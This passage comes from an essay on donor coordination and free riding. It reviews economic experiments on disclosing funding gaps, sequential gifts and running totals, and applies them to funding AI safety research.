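| 3 | 35.5% | −2.0 points | −8.2 points |
| 4 | 41.4% | +3.9 points | +4.5 points |

The last column comes from a regression that estimates the effect of disclosure on the share of players who give as −46.3 percentage points plus 12.7 points for each gift in the total gap, which is the number of gifts the two projects can use between them. On this estimate, disclosure reduces giving when the total gap is two or three and raises it slightly when the gap is four. Adjusting for how much each player cared about other people's payoffs, which Takeuchi and Seki measured with a questionnaire, hardly changed the figures.

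The regression assumes that the effect grows by the same amount with each extra gift, but the raw figures suggest that it doesn't. Nearly all of the fall occurred when each project could use only one gift. That case came up 16 times in the groups with disclosure, so the 7.8% represents five of a possible 64 gifts. The fall is too large to dismiss as chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

Disclosure helped players choose between the projects. When one project could use two gifts and the other only one, 27.9% of players gave to the first and 7.6% to the second. When they could use three and one, the shares were 30.3% and 9.2%. As a result, projects received fewer gifts that they couldn't use.

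| Result of the round | With disclosure (120 rounds) | Without disclosure (160 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Both gaps filled exactly | 7 (5.8%) | 9 (5.6%) |
| Too few gifts, none wasted | 105 (87.5%) | 122 (76.3%) |
| Wasted gifts could have covered any shortage | 4 (3.3%) | 13 (8.1%) |
| Wasted gifts could have covered only part of the shortage | 4 (3.3%) | 16 (10.0%) |

Groups wasted at least one gift in 6.7% of rounds with disclosure and 18.1% without it. But they were no more likely to fill both gaps exactly, because rounds with too few gifts became more common.

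Takeuchi and Seki label the second row "free riding", which can mislead in two ways. The label includes rounds in which three players gave and the projects could have used a fourth gift. It also excludes some rounds without disclosure only because players who didn't know the gap gave more than was needed. When each project could use one gift, the label applied to 15 of 16 rounds with disclosure but only 16 of 28 without it. When each could use two, it applied to 87% of rounds with disclosure and 85% without it. The researchers compared these counts by eye, without a statistical test. A test that treated every round as independent would find the drop in wasted gifts significant, but ten rounds played by the same four people are not independent, and there were only 28 groups.

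To measure the combined effect, Takeuchi and Seki scored each group's payoff from 0, the worst possible in that round, to 1, the best. The average was 0.569 with disclosure and 0.526 without it, again not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.13). A group in which nobody gives would still score about 0.31 on average, because wasted gifts can leave a group worse off than no gifts. Measured from that baseline, groups with disclosure got about 37% of the way to the best possible result, and groups without it got about 31%.

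Takeuchi and Seki (2023) added an online experiment in a later version of the study, published under the same title. They reached the same conclusion, that disclosure improves coordination and makes free riding worse.

### Why players ignored the small gaps

Takeuchi and Seki hypothesize that players who cared about the group held back for fear of wasting their gifts. If each project can use only one gift and players can't communicate, two players may choose the same project, and one of them loses 500 points for nothing. The hypothesis fits the results, since giving collapsed when a surplus was easiest to create.

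The worry about duplicating another player's gift doesn't easily explain how far giving fell. When each project can use only one gift, a player who wants to maximize the group's payoff should give if she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that nobody else will choose the same project. If the three other players favour neither project, the chance is above 50% as long as each of them gives less than about 41% of the time. More than half of all players gave in the first round, so the worry was reasonable at first. But players saw one another's choices after every round, and only 7.8% gave when each project could use only one gift. At that rate, a gift had nearly a 90% chance of being useful.

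Another possible explanation lies in the payoffs. If each project can use one gift and two players give, the givers each end the round with 500 points, the same as if nobody had given, while the other two players each end with 1,000. If the projects can use three gifts in total and receive them, the givers each end with 750 and the player who gave nothing ends with 1,250. If they can use four and everyone gives, everyone ends with 1,000. Players willing to do their share, but not to pay for others who gave nothing, would therefore have given least when the gap was smallest.

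How real donors would respond depends on which explanation is right. Fear of waste should fade if a charity can keep a surplus for next year, or if donors can see what others have already given, but reluctance to pay for others would remain. There is some evidence that fear of waste is not the only cause. In a later experiment, reported in *Overcoming problems of coordination and freeriding in a game* (Takeuchi and Seki, 2023), players could watch gifts arrive in real time, and free riding was still more common when the gap was small. Ritsumeikan University's *Mechanisms to encourage people to cooperate in a social dilemma*, an article about Takeuchi's research, compares this to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others could also help.

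The Center on Long-Term Risk's $400,000 gap is small in the same sense, because it can be filled without most donors contributing. If AI safety donors behave like these students, a group would do worst by publishing a gap of this kind. But donors who have already set aside money to give have less reason to resent paying.

### Good and bad news about a project's returns

Donors may also learn how much good each dollar does. Aksoy and Krasteva (2020) argue in *When does less information translate into more giving to public goods?* that the effect of this information on giving depends on how generous the donors are. In the earlier examples with different projects, the effect depended on how quickly a project's returns diminished. In Aksoy and Krasteva's setup, each token returns the same amount however many people give, so the effect depends entirely on the donors.

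In their model, a person cares about her own earnings and, to a degree that varies from person to person, about the group's average earnings. She also dislikes earning less than the average. The least generous people give nothing, the most generous give everything, and those in between give as much as they expect others to give on average. If each token given returns v to every member of a group of three, a person gives nothing when the weight she puts on the group's average is below

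3(1 − v)/(3v − 1).

This cut-off is 9 when v is 0.4, 3 when it is 0.5, and 1.5 when it is 0.6. People who know only that v is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 act as if it were 0.5, so their cut-off is 3. Few people in a selfish group pass that cut-off, so learning that v is 0.4 reduces giving only slightly, while learning that it is 0.6 leads some people to start giving. In a generous group, most people already pass it, so learning that v is 0.6 increases giving only slightly, while learning that it is 0.4 can stop many people from giving.

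In the first stage of the experiment, 360 people played a similar game online, in which they stated how much they would give for every possible average gift by the others. Aksoy and Krasteva used the answers to score each person's generosity and split the pool at the median. They then invited people from one half or the other to sessions at Texas A&M University, and 111 took part. Participants knew which half they were playing with. They played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, in groups of three that changed every round, and v was 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Only some participants learned v before deciding.

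The table shows the average share of tokens given. The model rows use Aksoy and Krasteva's illustrative values, applied to groups of three. They show the predicted pattern and are not forecasts for these participants.

| Group | v unknown | v known to be 0.4 | v known to be 0.6 | Average with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less generous, model | 10% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Less generous, experiment | 18% | 22% | 33% | 28% |
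| More generous, model | 64% | 10% | 84% | 47% |
| More generous, experiment | 62% | 46% | 61% | 53% |

Disclosure raised giving in the less generous groups because good news increased it (p = 0.005) and bad news had no significant effect. In the more generous groups, bad news reduced giving (p = 0.016) and good news had no significant effect. Average giving therefore moved in the directions the model predicts.

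In the generous groups, the drop in total giving overstates the harm from disclosure. A token given when v is 0.4 returns 1.2 to the group, for a net gain of 0.2, while a token given when v is 0.6 brings a net gain of 0.8. Disclosure mostly reduced these groups' giving of the less valuable tokens. Based on the experiment's averages, their giving fell by about 14%, but their gain from it fell by only about 7%. In the less generous groups, giving rose by about 55% and the gain by about 74%. Publishing v was therefore better for both kinds of group than the change in donations alone suggests.

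The evidence for harm is also weaker than the evidence for benefit. In the regressions, the overall increase in the less generous groups is significant at the 5% level, but the decrease in the more generous groups is significant only at the 10% level. Both results may be less certain than that, because the regressions allow for each person's ten decisions being related but not for people in the same session influencing one another. There were only six sessions for four combinations of generosity and disclosure, and because groups changed every round, one unusually generous person could influence a whole session.

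People may also need practice before information about returns affects how much they give. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023), in *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, found that changing the return on a gift did not affect contributions when participants decided only once. Their participants included students and people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Someone who gives to an AI safety group only once may be more like these participants than like students in the tenth round of a repeated experiment.

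### When a project needs a minimum sum

Projects in the experiments so far could use a single gift. With a threshold public good, which needs a minimum total, donors may also want to know what the project is worth to the others, since that affects how much the others are likely to give. *The Effect of Incomplete Information in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment* (Marks and Croson, 1999) compared groups that had this information with groups that had only some of it. It found no significant difference in how often groups funded the project or in how much they gave. This fits Barbieri and Malueg's theoretical conclusion that the shortfall is not caused by donors' ignorance of what the project is worth to one another. The result is weak evidence about the effect of publishing a gap, because the experiment limited what people knew about one another, not what they knew about the minimum.

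Donors who know how much each project needs can still fail to fund one if they don't know which project the others will support. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014) studied this at the University of Bologna in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*. Participants played 12 rounds in fixed groups of four, and each had 55 tokens a round. A token kept was worth two points. A project needed at least 132 tokens, or 60% of the group's total for the round. If a project reached that threshold, each member received one point for every token the group had given it, plus a bonus that was usually 30 points. If it fell short, the tokens given to it were lost.

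A participant who keeps everything earns 110 points in a round when no project succeeds. If all four give 33 tokens to the same project, each earns 206. If they give 33 each but split between two projects, each earns 44. Giving is therefore worthwhile for someone who expects the others to choose the same project, but a wrong guess can leave them with less than if they had kept everything.

Corazzini and colleagues varied only the number of projects each group had (one or four) and whether one project stood out from the others. All groups could see each project's minimum and bonus, so they always knew the amount needed. Each row of the table covers 12 groups.

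| Projects available | Rounds in which a project succeeded | Average tokens given | Average points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80.6% | 37.4 | 189 |
| Four identical | 47.9% | 28.3 | 143 |
| Four, one better than the rest | 80.6% | 36.2 | 188 |
| Four identical, one recommended at random | 63.2% | 30.2 | 166 |
| Four, one worse than the rest | 37.5% | 27.2 | 130 |

Adding three identical projects reduced the success rate from 80.6% to 47.9%. Most of the drop came in the early rounds. In the first round, three quarters of the groups with one project succeeded, while none with four identical projects did. By the last four rounds, the rates were 79% and 56%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Participants also gave less when they had more choices, averaging 28.3 tokens each. That is about 113 for a group of four, which would have missed the minimum even if all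 of it had gone to one project. A third of the participants earned less over the 12 rounds than they would have by keeping every token.

When the bonus on three of the four projects was lowered to 20 points, participants gave almost nothing to those three, and groups succeeded as often as if the remaining project had been the only one. They were better off with one clearly best project than with four equally good ones.

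A recommendation chosen at random had less effect. At the start, the computer suggested one of four identical projects to each group, and participants mostly followed the suggestion. The success rate was 63.2%, between the rates for one project and for four identical projects without a recommendation, and not significantly different from either. With only 12 groups of each kind, the experiment was too small to show whether an arbitrary recommendation helps a little or a lot.

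Standing out did not help a project that was slightly worse than the others. In the last version, one project offered a bonus of 30 and the other three offered 40, so the one offering 30 was the easiest to agree on. If a group split the cost equally, each member would have earned 206 points from funding that project, compared with 216 from funding one of the others. Participants mostly pursued the extra ten points, couldn't agree on which of the three better projects to fund, and did worst of all.

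These groups had only enough tokens to fund one project. Corazzini and colleagues therefore gave other groups four times as many tokens and the same four identical projects. The richer groups could have funded all four with 60% of their tokens, but did so in only 24% of rounds. They funded at least one in 77% of rounds. On average they gave 44% of their tokens, compared with 68% in the groups with one project. When participants had enough to fund everything, getting one project funded was easier, but free riding was more tempting. Recommending a project at random didn't improve the richer groups' overall results.

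Donors need different information for the two kinds of coordination. Takeuchi and Seki point out that players in the Bologna experiment had to put their money into the same project, while players in Takeuchi and Seki's experiments had to spread it across projects. A list that names one AI safety group as the best could help several donors raise the minimum a new organization needs. If the group is established and has room for only two more hires, the same list could lead donors to give it too much. Those donors also need to know how big the group's funding gap is and how much of it others have filled.

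A large donor can also provide the focal point that participants in Bologna lacked. *Coordinated selection of collective action* (Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with unequal wealth and preferences, found that groups tended to fund the project their wealthiest member preferred. The other members might have agreed on a project they liked better, but the wealthiest member's choice was easier to settle on. Smaller AI safety donors who copy Coefficient Giving's choices may similarly avoid scattering their money, but fund fewer of the projects that only they would have chosen.

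### Small stakes and other people's money

Mistakes cost participants little in all of these experiments. In Takeuchi and Seki's game, a useful gift cost the giver 250 yen, a little over $2, and the researchers paid for only two of the ten rounds, picked at random. In Aksoy and Krasteva's, someone who gave all 20 tokens when v was unknown gave up $5 on average if the researchers chose that round for payment. A person might ignore a 10% chance of wasting $2 but spend weeks investigating a similar chance of wasting $100,000. She might also give $2 to be pleasant but think much harder about whether another donor should pay the $100,000. Higher stakes could therefore strengthen either the coordination that disclosure makes possible or the free riding.

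The participants were mostly students. About half of those in the Ritsumeikan experiment studied economics, but that made no difference to how often they gave. Their inexperience is probably a bigger problem. Most of the Ritsumeikan students had never taken part in an economic experiment, whereas a professional grantmaker has seen how other funders behave over several years. The Bologna groups with four identical projects improved a lot after only four rounds, so early-round results may exaggerate how badly experienced donors coordinate.

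Talking would also have made the games much easier. Takeuchi and Seki's smallest gaps took two players to fill, and those players could have agreed who would give to which project. The Bologna groups could have picked a shape on the screen and all given to it. AI safety's large funders can talk to one another, so for them the experiments are more informative about cases where they haven't spoken or don't trust what they hear. Thousands of small donors can't all talk to one another, so their position is closer to that of the players, although the experimental groups had only three or four members and in most groups nobody was much richer than the rest.

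Participants also saw an exact funding gap or return from a source with no reason to lie, whereas AI safety donors often have to rely on estimates from the groups that want the money.

The most important limitation for AI safety is that players kept whatever they didn't give. None of the experiments gave participants a fixed sum for charity and asked them to divide it between a project with a small gap and another good cause. A researcher could come close to this by repeating Takeuchi and Seki's game but sending any points a player withholds to a charity of her choice. If giving still collapsed when the gap was small, self-interest could not be the reason.

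A site such as grantmaking.ai could test how disclosure affects real donors by showing the funding gap on randomly chosen listings and leaving it off the rest. It would need to track where donors sent their money as well as how much each listed group received, because otherwise a gift that moved to a better project would be counted as a loss.

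## What changes when donors see what others have given

AI safety donors often give one after another, and several large funders publish their grants, so later donors can respond to earlier gifts, and earlier donors know this. In 1994 Hal Varian, who helped develop the standard model of private giving, showed that giving in sequence can make free riding worse. Yet fundraisers regularly announce large gifts early in a campaign, which they probably would not do if it reduced the amount they raised.

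### Why giving in turn can lower the total

Take the two donors from the standard example, who have 30 each and whose utility is ln(what she keeps) + ln(total given). When they give at the same time, each gives 10 and the total is 20. Now suppose the first donor gives g, the second sees it, and the first can't give again. The second does best by giving half of 30 − g, which brings the total to (30 + g)/2. Each unit from the first donor therefore adds only half a unit to the total. Multiplying what she keeps by the total, as before, gives her a score of

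(30 − g)(30 + g)/2 = (900 − g²)/2.

The first donor's score is highest when that donor gives nothing. The second donor then gives 15, and the total falls from 20 to 15. The first donor's score rises from 400 to 450, while the second's falls from 400 to 225.

The result depends on the first donor being unable to give again. Vesterlund (2002) shows in *The informational value of sequential fundraising* that if the first donor can add to her gift while the second is deciding, the total is the same as when they give at the same time. In the example, each gives 10, because the second donor no longer believes that the first has finished. Vesterlund also doubts that a fundraiser would turn down a second gift. Some donors can commit themselves, however. Good Ventures did so by announcing its 2014 grants in advance, although it committed to large gifts.

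Varian's result also requires the first donor to be confident that someone will follow. If there is a 90% chance that the second donor gives, the first donor now gives 6 in case hers is the only gift, and the total is 18 if the second donor does give. An early donor to an unknown AI safety group may have little reason to expect a follower, so Varian's result applies better to an established group that Coefficient Giving is likely to support.

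### A test with a keen donor and a less keen one

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested the prediction with 192 people at the University of Nottingham. In each of 15 rounds, the computer paired a player who benefited a lot from gifts with one who benefited less. Players kept the same role throughout but met different partners. Each had 17 tokens to keep or give, and the benefit from each further token fell as the total given rose. A player whose partner gave nothing did best by giving 15 tokens in the high-benefit role and 6 in the low-benefit role.

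If both players choose at once and care only about their own earnings, the keener player gives 15 tokens and the other gives nothing. If the keener player goes first, she can give nothing and leave the other to give 6. She gets less of the public good this way, but she earns more overall because she keeps all her tokens.

| Order of giving | Predicted total | Actual total | Keener player's predicted earnings | Keener player's actual earnings |
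|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 15 | 14.3 | 1,150 | 1,289 |
| Less keen player first | 15 | 13.3 | 1,150 | 1,293 |
| Keener player first | 6 | 10.2 | 1,340 | 1,203 |

The total was lowest when the keener player went first, as Varian predicted. The difference from each of the other two versions was statistically significant (p = 0.029), although each version had only four independent groups of players. But the fall was less than half as large as predicted. The keener players also earned less when they went first than when both players chose at once, although going first was supposed to be an advantage.

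One reason is that second players were willing to lose money to punish a stingy first player. In 49% of the games where the less keen player went first, the second player gave less than the amount that would have earned her the most. Across both orders of play, about two thirds of such punishments followed a first gift of two tokens or fewer. Punishment became more common in the last five rounds, and generous responses became rarer.

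In another version of the game, the less keen player benefited so little from gifts that she would give only 2 on her own. The keener player should then give 15 whoever goes first, and total giving was about the same in every order. But the order affected who paid. When the keener player went first, she usually paid for nearly everything, and the second player rarely rewarded her by contributing more. Both kinds of player earned more by going second.

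Gächter and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, in which the two players benefited almost equally and the order of giving had little effect on the total by the end. The loss Varian predicted therefore seems most likely when one donor is somewhat keener than another. If she is far keener, as Coefficient Giving may be about much AI safety research, she'll fund the work anyway. The experiment also suggests that a large donor who gives generously first shouldn't expect smaller donors to give more out of gratitude.

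### Gifts that get a project started

Varian's model assumes that every dollar does some good, starting with the first. Andreoni changed this assumption in a 1998 paper, which Vesterlund summarises. If a project has a fixed cost, there may be one equilibrium in which donors fund it and another in which they don't. A fundraiser can rule out the second by arranging large early gifts, known as lead gifts.

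Suppose a new lab needs 100 to open and is worth 15 to each of ten donors. If each gives 10, the lab opens and each is better off by 5. But if nobody else is giving, no donor will pay 100 for something worth 15 to her, so the lab can also remain unfunded, with all ten giving nothing. If an outside donor then announces a gift of 90, any one of the ten would pay the last 10 if she thought the others wouldn't, so all ten giving nothing is no longer an equilibrium. A gift of 50 would not be enough, since no donor would pay the remaining 50 alone.

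After the lead gift, the donors no longer fear that the lab won't open, but each would still rather another donor paid the last 10. The ten donors are now in the same position as Alice and Bob in the giver's dilemma.

Even without an outside donor, giving in turn can help a project that needs a minimum sum. *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods* reports a two-player experiment in which players funded such a project more often, and earned more, when one gave after seeing the other's gift. If the project costs 10 and is worth 8 to each player, the first can give 3 and leave the second to choose between paying 7 and losing the project. A purely self-interested second player would pay. In the experiment, second players often punished a first player who gave less than half the minimum, but giving in turn still improved the results overall.

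### Gifts as evidence of quality

Donors can also learn from a visible gift whether a charity is any good. In Vesterlund's model, a charity is equally likely to be valuable or useless, and its two donors don't know which at first. The charity chooses whether it will announce the first donor's gift, and both donors see that choice. The first donor then decides whether to pay to find out how good the charity is before she gives.

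This information can have a large effect on giving. Suppose two donors have 30 each, and each one's utility is √(what she keeps) + v√(total given), where v is 1 for a valuable charity and 0 for a useless one. If neither knows which it is, they give about 6.7 between them. If both know it is valuable, they give 20, and if both know it is useless, they give nothing. Announcing an informed donor's gift can therefore triple a valuable charity's income or reduce a useless one's to zero.

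The first donor has a reason to mislead the second, because she benefits if the second gives more. A small gift is weak evidence that the charity is good, since a donor who hadn't checked the charity might make one too, so she must give more than such a donor would. A good charity in the model can therefore end up with more than it would have received if everyone had known its quality from the start, because announcing the first gift informs the second donor and also leads the first to give more than she otherwise would.

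In Vesterlund's model, the second donor must know both the size of the gift and who made it. A running total alone is much weaker evidence, because it may come from people who never looked at the charity. It matters even more whether the followers believe the first donor did her own research. If five AI safety donors each copy Coefficient Giving, a sixth may see six funders in agreement when only one has evaluated the work.

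Vesterlund reports figures from a national telethon that Silverman and colleagues studied in 1984. The organisers divided 20 hours into 15-minute intervals and tried to alternate between three formats. The telethon raised an average of $771 an hour when local presenters read out donors' names and pledges, $412 an hour when they did not, and $312 an hour during national entertainment without announcements. The organisers often departed from the schedule, and in the last three hours they read out more pledges because they believed it was working, but the results favoured announcements even without those hours. Some callers may have delayed their pledges to hear their names on air, in which case the announcements shifted gifts between intervals and raised less extra money than the figures suggest.

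### Giving what others give

The models so far assume that a donor cares about what a project achieves, not whether her gift is fair or normal. If she wants to do what others do, someone else's large gift may lead her to give more, even when it makes her own gift less useful. Kurzban et al. (2001) suggest that players in public goods experiments want to match the others in their group, and dislike both free riding and being taken advantage of.

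Fairness to the group doesn't fully explain this. *Can charitable appeals identify and exploit belief heterogeneity?* (Drouvelis and Marx, 2022) describes an experiment by Bardsley and Sausgruber in which people responded to what a different group had given. The participants owed that group nothing, so they were probably taking its behaviour as a guide to what was normal. The paper also cites a review of laboratory studies in which half or more of the participants gave more when others did, usually by slightly less than a dollar for each extra dollar the others gave.

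Field studies point the same way. List and Lucking-Reiley's 2002 experiment, run during a university's capital campaign, tested the effect of seed money, the sum a campaign already has when it starts asking for donations. Shang and Croson's 2009 experiment tested the effect of telling donors about other people's gifts. Drouvelis and Marx cite both among the research they describe as showing that people give more when they hear that others have given a lot. However, several of the studies told people about gifts larger than most would have expected, and an ordinary running total may be less impressive.

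Drouvelis and Marx tested what happens when donors learn of an ordinary average gift. They paid 382 Americans $4 to complete an online survey about court decisions, then asked whether they wanted to give up to $3 of it to one of six charities fighting the pandemic. The average gift was 64 cents, but participants guessed that others had given 89 cents on average. Telling everyone the true average might therefore have lowered giving among the many who had guessed too high. Only 49 participants (13%) said they would give more if others gave $1 on average than if others gave 50 cents.

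A few weeks later, the researchers invited the same people back. Before deciding, some read the average gift, while others read that 43% of people had given something or that 35% had given at least $1. Most seem to have missed this information. When asked what others would give, only 34% of those told the average guessed a figure close to it. The other two messages changed people's guesses even less, and none of the three clearly affected the gifts of people who had guessed high differently from the gifts of those who had guessed low.

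In a second experiment with 116 people, the researchers put the 43% figure in bold near the top of the page. This raised the share guessing between 40% and 50% by 24 percentage points, but 69% still guessed outside that range. Again, the researchers found no clear effect on gifts, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial one. The experiments are better evidence about attention than about norms. A person deciding what to do with $3 has little reason to read carefully, whereas a donor choosing between AI safety labs may study every earlier grant.

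Donors may also respond differently to a total than to a list of gifts. In *Identifiability of Individual Contributions in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment*, Croson and Marks showed groups either their total contributions, a list of individual gifts with names, or a list without names. Groups that saw the anonymous list contributed the least and coordinated worst. Croson and Marks think names helped because people cared about their reputations. The anonymous list may have done harm by showing players that some people gave little and could not be identified.

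### Running totals on a crowdfunding site

US schoolteachers post projects on the website DonorsChoose to ask for classroom supplies. Each project shows the amount needed, the total raised so far, the number of donors and a deadline four months after posting. A project gets the money only if it reaches its target. Otherwise, donors can take a refund or move their money to another project. *Why give if others will?* (Tajali and Saboury, 2025) analysed 14.7 million gifts to 2.3 million of these projects.

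In their model, a donor considers how likely later donors are to give the rest of the money needed. A high total so far and a distant deadline both make this more likely, so she has a reason to give less. She may also decide to pay the whole remaining amount, which becomes more attractive as that amount shrinks.

The data broadly fit. For each percentage point of its target that a project had already raised, the next gift was smaller by 0.05 percentage points of the target. For a $500 project early in its campaign, going from 20% to 60% funded would reduce the next gift by about $10. For each 1% of the four months that had passed, the gift was 0.03 points larger. The chance that a donor would complete the project rose by 0.45 percentage points for each point already raised.

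The evidence that donors respond to the running total is weaker than it looks. Tajali and Saboury leave out gifts that completed a project when they measure gift size. If a project has raised 80% of its target, any further gift they count must be less than 20% of the target, so gifts would tend to shrink as the total rises even if donors ignored it. Completion would also become more likely, since an ordinary gift is more likely to finish a project that needs only a little more.

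The result also changes direction when the researchers leave out each project's first gift, which may come from someone who knows the teacher, or when they leave out projects with more than 40 gifts. In either case, gifts grow very slightly as the total rises. Tajali and Saboury reply that attractive projects draw both a high total and large new gifts, which would hide some free riding. This is plausible, but the evidence for free riding on past gifts then depends partly on an argument about bias.

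Their finding about time holds under both changes. But the main estimates imply that the effect of time disappears once a project is a little over half funded, and donors might give more near a deadline because they feel sorry for the teacher. The data also include only people who gave, so they omit anyone who looked at a nearly complete project and decided to leave it to others, which is the free riding the study is meant to detect.

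### Watching gifts arrive

Takeuchi and Seki thought the fear of wasting money had discouraged giving in their earlier experiment, and they hoped to remove it by letting players see gifts as they arrived. In the new experiment, 144 students at Ritsumeikan University took part online in groups of six. As before, two projects could each use one to three gifts, and a useful gift cost the giver 500 points and returned 250 to everyone in the group.

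Each round lasted 30 seconds. A player could give at any time but couldn't take the gift back, and everyone saw the two totals change immediately. Fourteen groups knew from the start how many gifts each project could use, while ten learned this only after the round. The table shows the averages alongside those from the earlier experiment. The score again runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| | Gifts hidden until the end of the round | Gifts visible as they arrived |
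|---|---|---|
| Players who gave, gap disclosed | 34.8% | 43% |
| Players who gave, gap not disclosed | 37.5% | 36% |
| Group's score, gap disclosed | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Group's score, gap not disclosed | 0.53 | 0.60 |

When gifts were visible, disclosing the gap significantly improved the groups' scores (p = 0.019), which it hadn't done when gifts were hidden. It still had no significant effect on how often people gave (p = 0.205). Groups that knew the gaps gave more when the projects needed more, while the other groups gave about the same regardless of need.

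The table can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the gifts, because all 24 new groups saw them. The experiment tested only the effect of disclosing the gap. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, a useful gift was worth 1,500 points to a group of six but only 1,000 to a group of four, which made giving more worthwhile in the larger groups. A cleaner test would keep the groups and payoffs the same and hide the running totals from half of the groups.

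Most of the improvement came from groups meeting more of a large need. Few gifts went to waste even in groups that didn't know the gaps, so the results don't really support Ritsumeikan University's description of the improvement as a fall in coordination failures.

The exception was again the smallest need. When each of the two projects could use only one gift, the statistical estimates suggest that knowing this made groups do worse. Groups that knew gave slowly and often left the projects short, losing about 32% of the possible gain. With larger needs, groups supplied around 70% of the gifts the projects could use.

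One of two explanations Takeuchi and Seki considered was that players held back in case somebody else gave at the same instant. If so, they argued, giving to a project that needed only one gift shouldn't depend on how many the other project needed. But players gave to such a project sooner and more often when the other project needed more. This isn't quite decisive, because the other project's greater need could draw players to it and make two simultaneous gifts to the first project less likely.

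The other explanation was "guilt-free" free riding. When two gifts are enough for a group of six, four people can keep their money without leaving anything unfunded, and each can tell herself that she is one of the four. To test this, Takeuchi and Seki counted how many of the players who had not given in the first ten seconds could hold back while the others still met the remaining need. The higher that number was, the less likely generous players were to give, even after the analysis controlled for how much each project still needed. The generous players had been identified with a questionnaire about sharing money, so they were people who would usually be expected to help.

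This explains why a running total may not help a small AI safety group. Everyone can see that the group is still short, but also that many other donors could close the gap. Waiting another day has no downside for a donor until the group has to turn down a good hire.

### When to publish a running total

For the lab that needed 100, a visible running total can help at first and cause delay later. At the start, a visible gift reassures donors that the lab may open. Once the lab has raised 90, it needs only one more gift of 10, and each of the ten donors can wait for someone else to give it. Suppose they all wait until the last day and then decide at random, as Alice and Bob did. If only two donors were interested, there would be a 44% chance that neither paid. With ten, the chance that nobody pays rises to 64%, because each extra donor makes the others more inclined to leave it to someone else.

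The fundraiser could avoid this by asking one donor to pay the last 10, or by asking each of the ten for 1 and explaining that the lab needs all of them. Both make clear whose gift matters, which a number on a website doesn't. Pledges that depend on other people's gifts can have a similar effect.

A running total of donations should be most useful for a new project that needs a minimum sum, especially if its first donors are known for careful research and let the project use their names. It can also stop people from giving to a group that has already raised all it can use. For an established lab where every dollar helps a little, the reassurance of seeing others give is worth less, and a high total mainly gives donors a reason to give less. That may be a good outcome if they give the savings to another good project.

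Donors also need to know whether the large funders have finished giving. If a lab reports that it has raised $300,000 of $400,000 while Coefficient Giving is still deciding, a small donor has good reason to wait. If Coefficient Giving has already given its share and said it won't give more this year, other donors have to fill the remaining $100,000. GiveWell took a similar approach in 2014, when it announced Good Ventures' grants first and did not disclose later totals.

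## Funding gaps in AI safety research and who fills them

Nobody appears to have published an experiment or a statistical study of how AI safety donors respond to one another's grants. The evidence consists of grant totals, surveys and funders' own accounts. Most of it can't separate a donor's response to someone else's gift from whatever else changed that year.

The closest statistical work covers science funding in general. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) reports that foundations cluster strongly around the same recipients. In 2019, 372 foundations gave to Harvard and 284 gave to MIT. Of these, 113 gave to both, or 40% of MIT's foundation donors. Creighton University shared 35% of its foundation donors with the University of Nebraska Foundation, and several of the shared donors were based in Nebraska. Funders with similar priorities or the same home state often support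 the same institutions, but this overlap doesn't show whether one foundation gives less because another has given.

A 2026 change at the Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closer to a test of whether one donor's money crowds out another's. Each earlier round had a single funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, but in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined the main round as a second. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the fund recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025. In the 2026 round it recommended $63.1 million, $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. If Tallinn supplied all the money in 2025, his giving barely changed when Moskovitz added $29 million. Complete crowding out would have cut Tallinn's giving to about $5 million.

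This is weak evidence that crowding out is low. The fund had forecast only $14–28 million for the round, so something else, such as better applications, probably led both men to give more. Tallinn might have given even more if Moskovitz had not taken part. The two also knowingly joined the same process, so their giving is little evidence of how a donor responds to reading about a grant afterwards. The gap between forecast and outcome may matter more to small donors, because anyone who planned around the forecast would have underestimated the round by at least $35 million.

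### How quickly returns fall

Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work on making AI reliable and secure (*Expert Survey*, 2025). Only 53 did. They scored areas in their own fields from 1 to 5 on importance and on whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. All but one gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions.

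Fifteen areas averaged at least 4 on both. About half of these involve testing models for dangerous abilities or monitoring what AI agents do. Giving each area its $10 million would cost $150 million, less than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026 alone. The field could still use more money than that, because the survey covered only one additional $10 million per area. It shows that researchers thought returns were high in early 2025, but not how quickly returns fall as funding grows. Several averages also rest on three or four people, who had some interest in saying that their own field could use the money. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as only directional.

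Other areas scored high on importance but low on the progress $10 million could achieve. Access control, which means limiting who can reach a model and how, averaged 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for progress. Securing the supply chain, the outside software and data that go into an AI system, averaged 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. If so, they resemble threshold public goods, and a donor who supplies a tenth of the necessary sum may achieve almost nothing. But the progress scores would also be low if only AI companies could do the work, since much of it concerns their own systems, and then a larger gift wouldn't help either.

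Some proposed organisations also need a large minimum budget. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an international body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control, and estimate that establishing it would cost about $50 million over two to three years. They base this on the scale of comparable organisations and give no detailed budget, so a smaller version might work. At $50 million, the body would need 5,000 gifts of $10,000, compared with forty for the Center on Long-Term Risk's expansion.

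FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, estimated how different sums would change what various AI safety groups achieve. According to its machine-written notes, many existing groups would survive without the gift. AI Digest, which runs public demonstrations of AI agents, has support from Coefficient Giving and wealthy individuals. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, has about four staff, and new money would mainly affect its size. The forecasts cover narrow outcomes, such as official citations by the end of 2028, and are not evidence of how much good the groups do. But if the notes are right about the groups' finances, most gifts to them pay for growth, and returns probably fall gradually.

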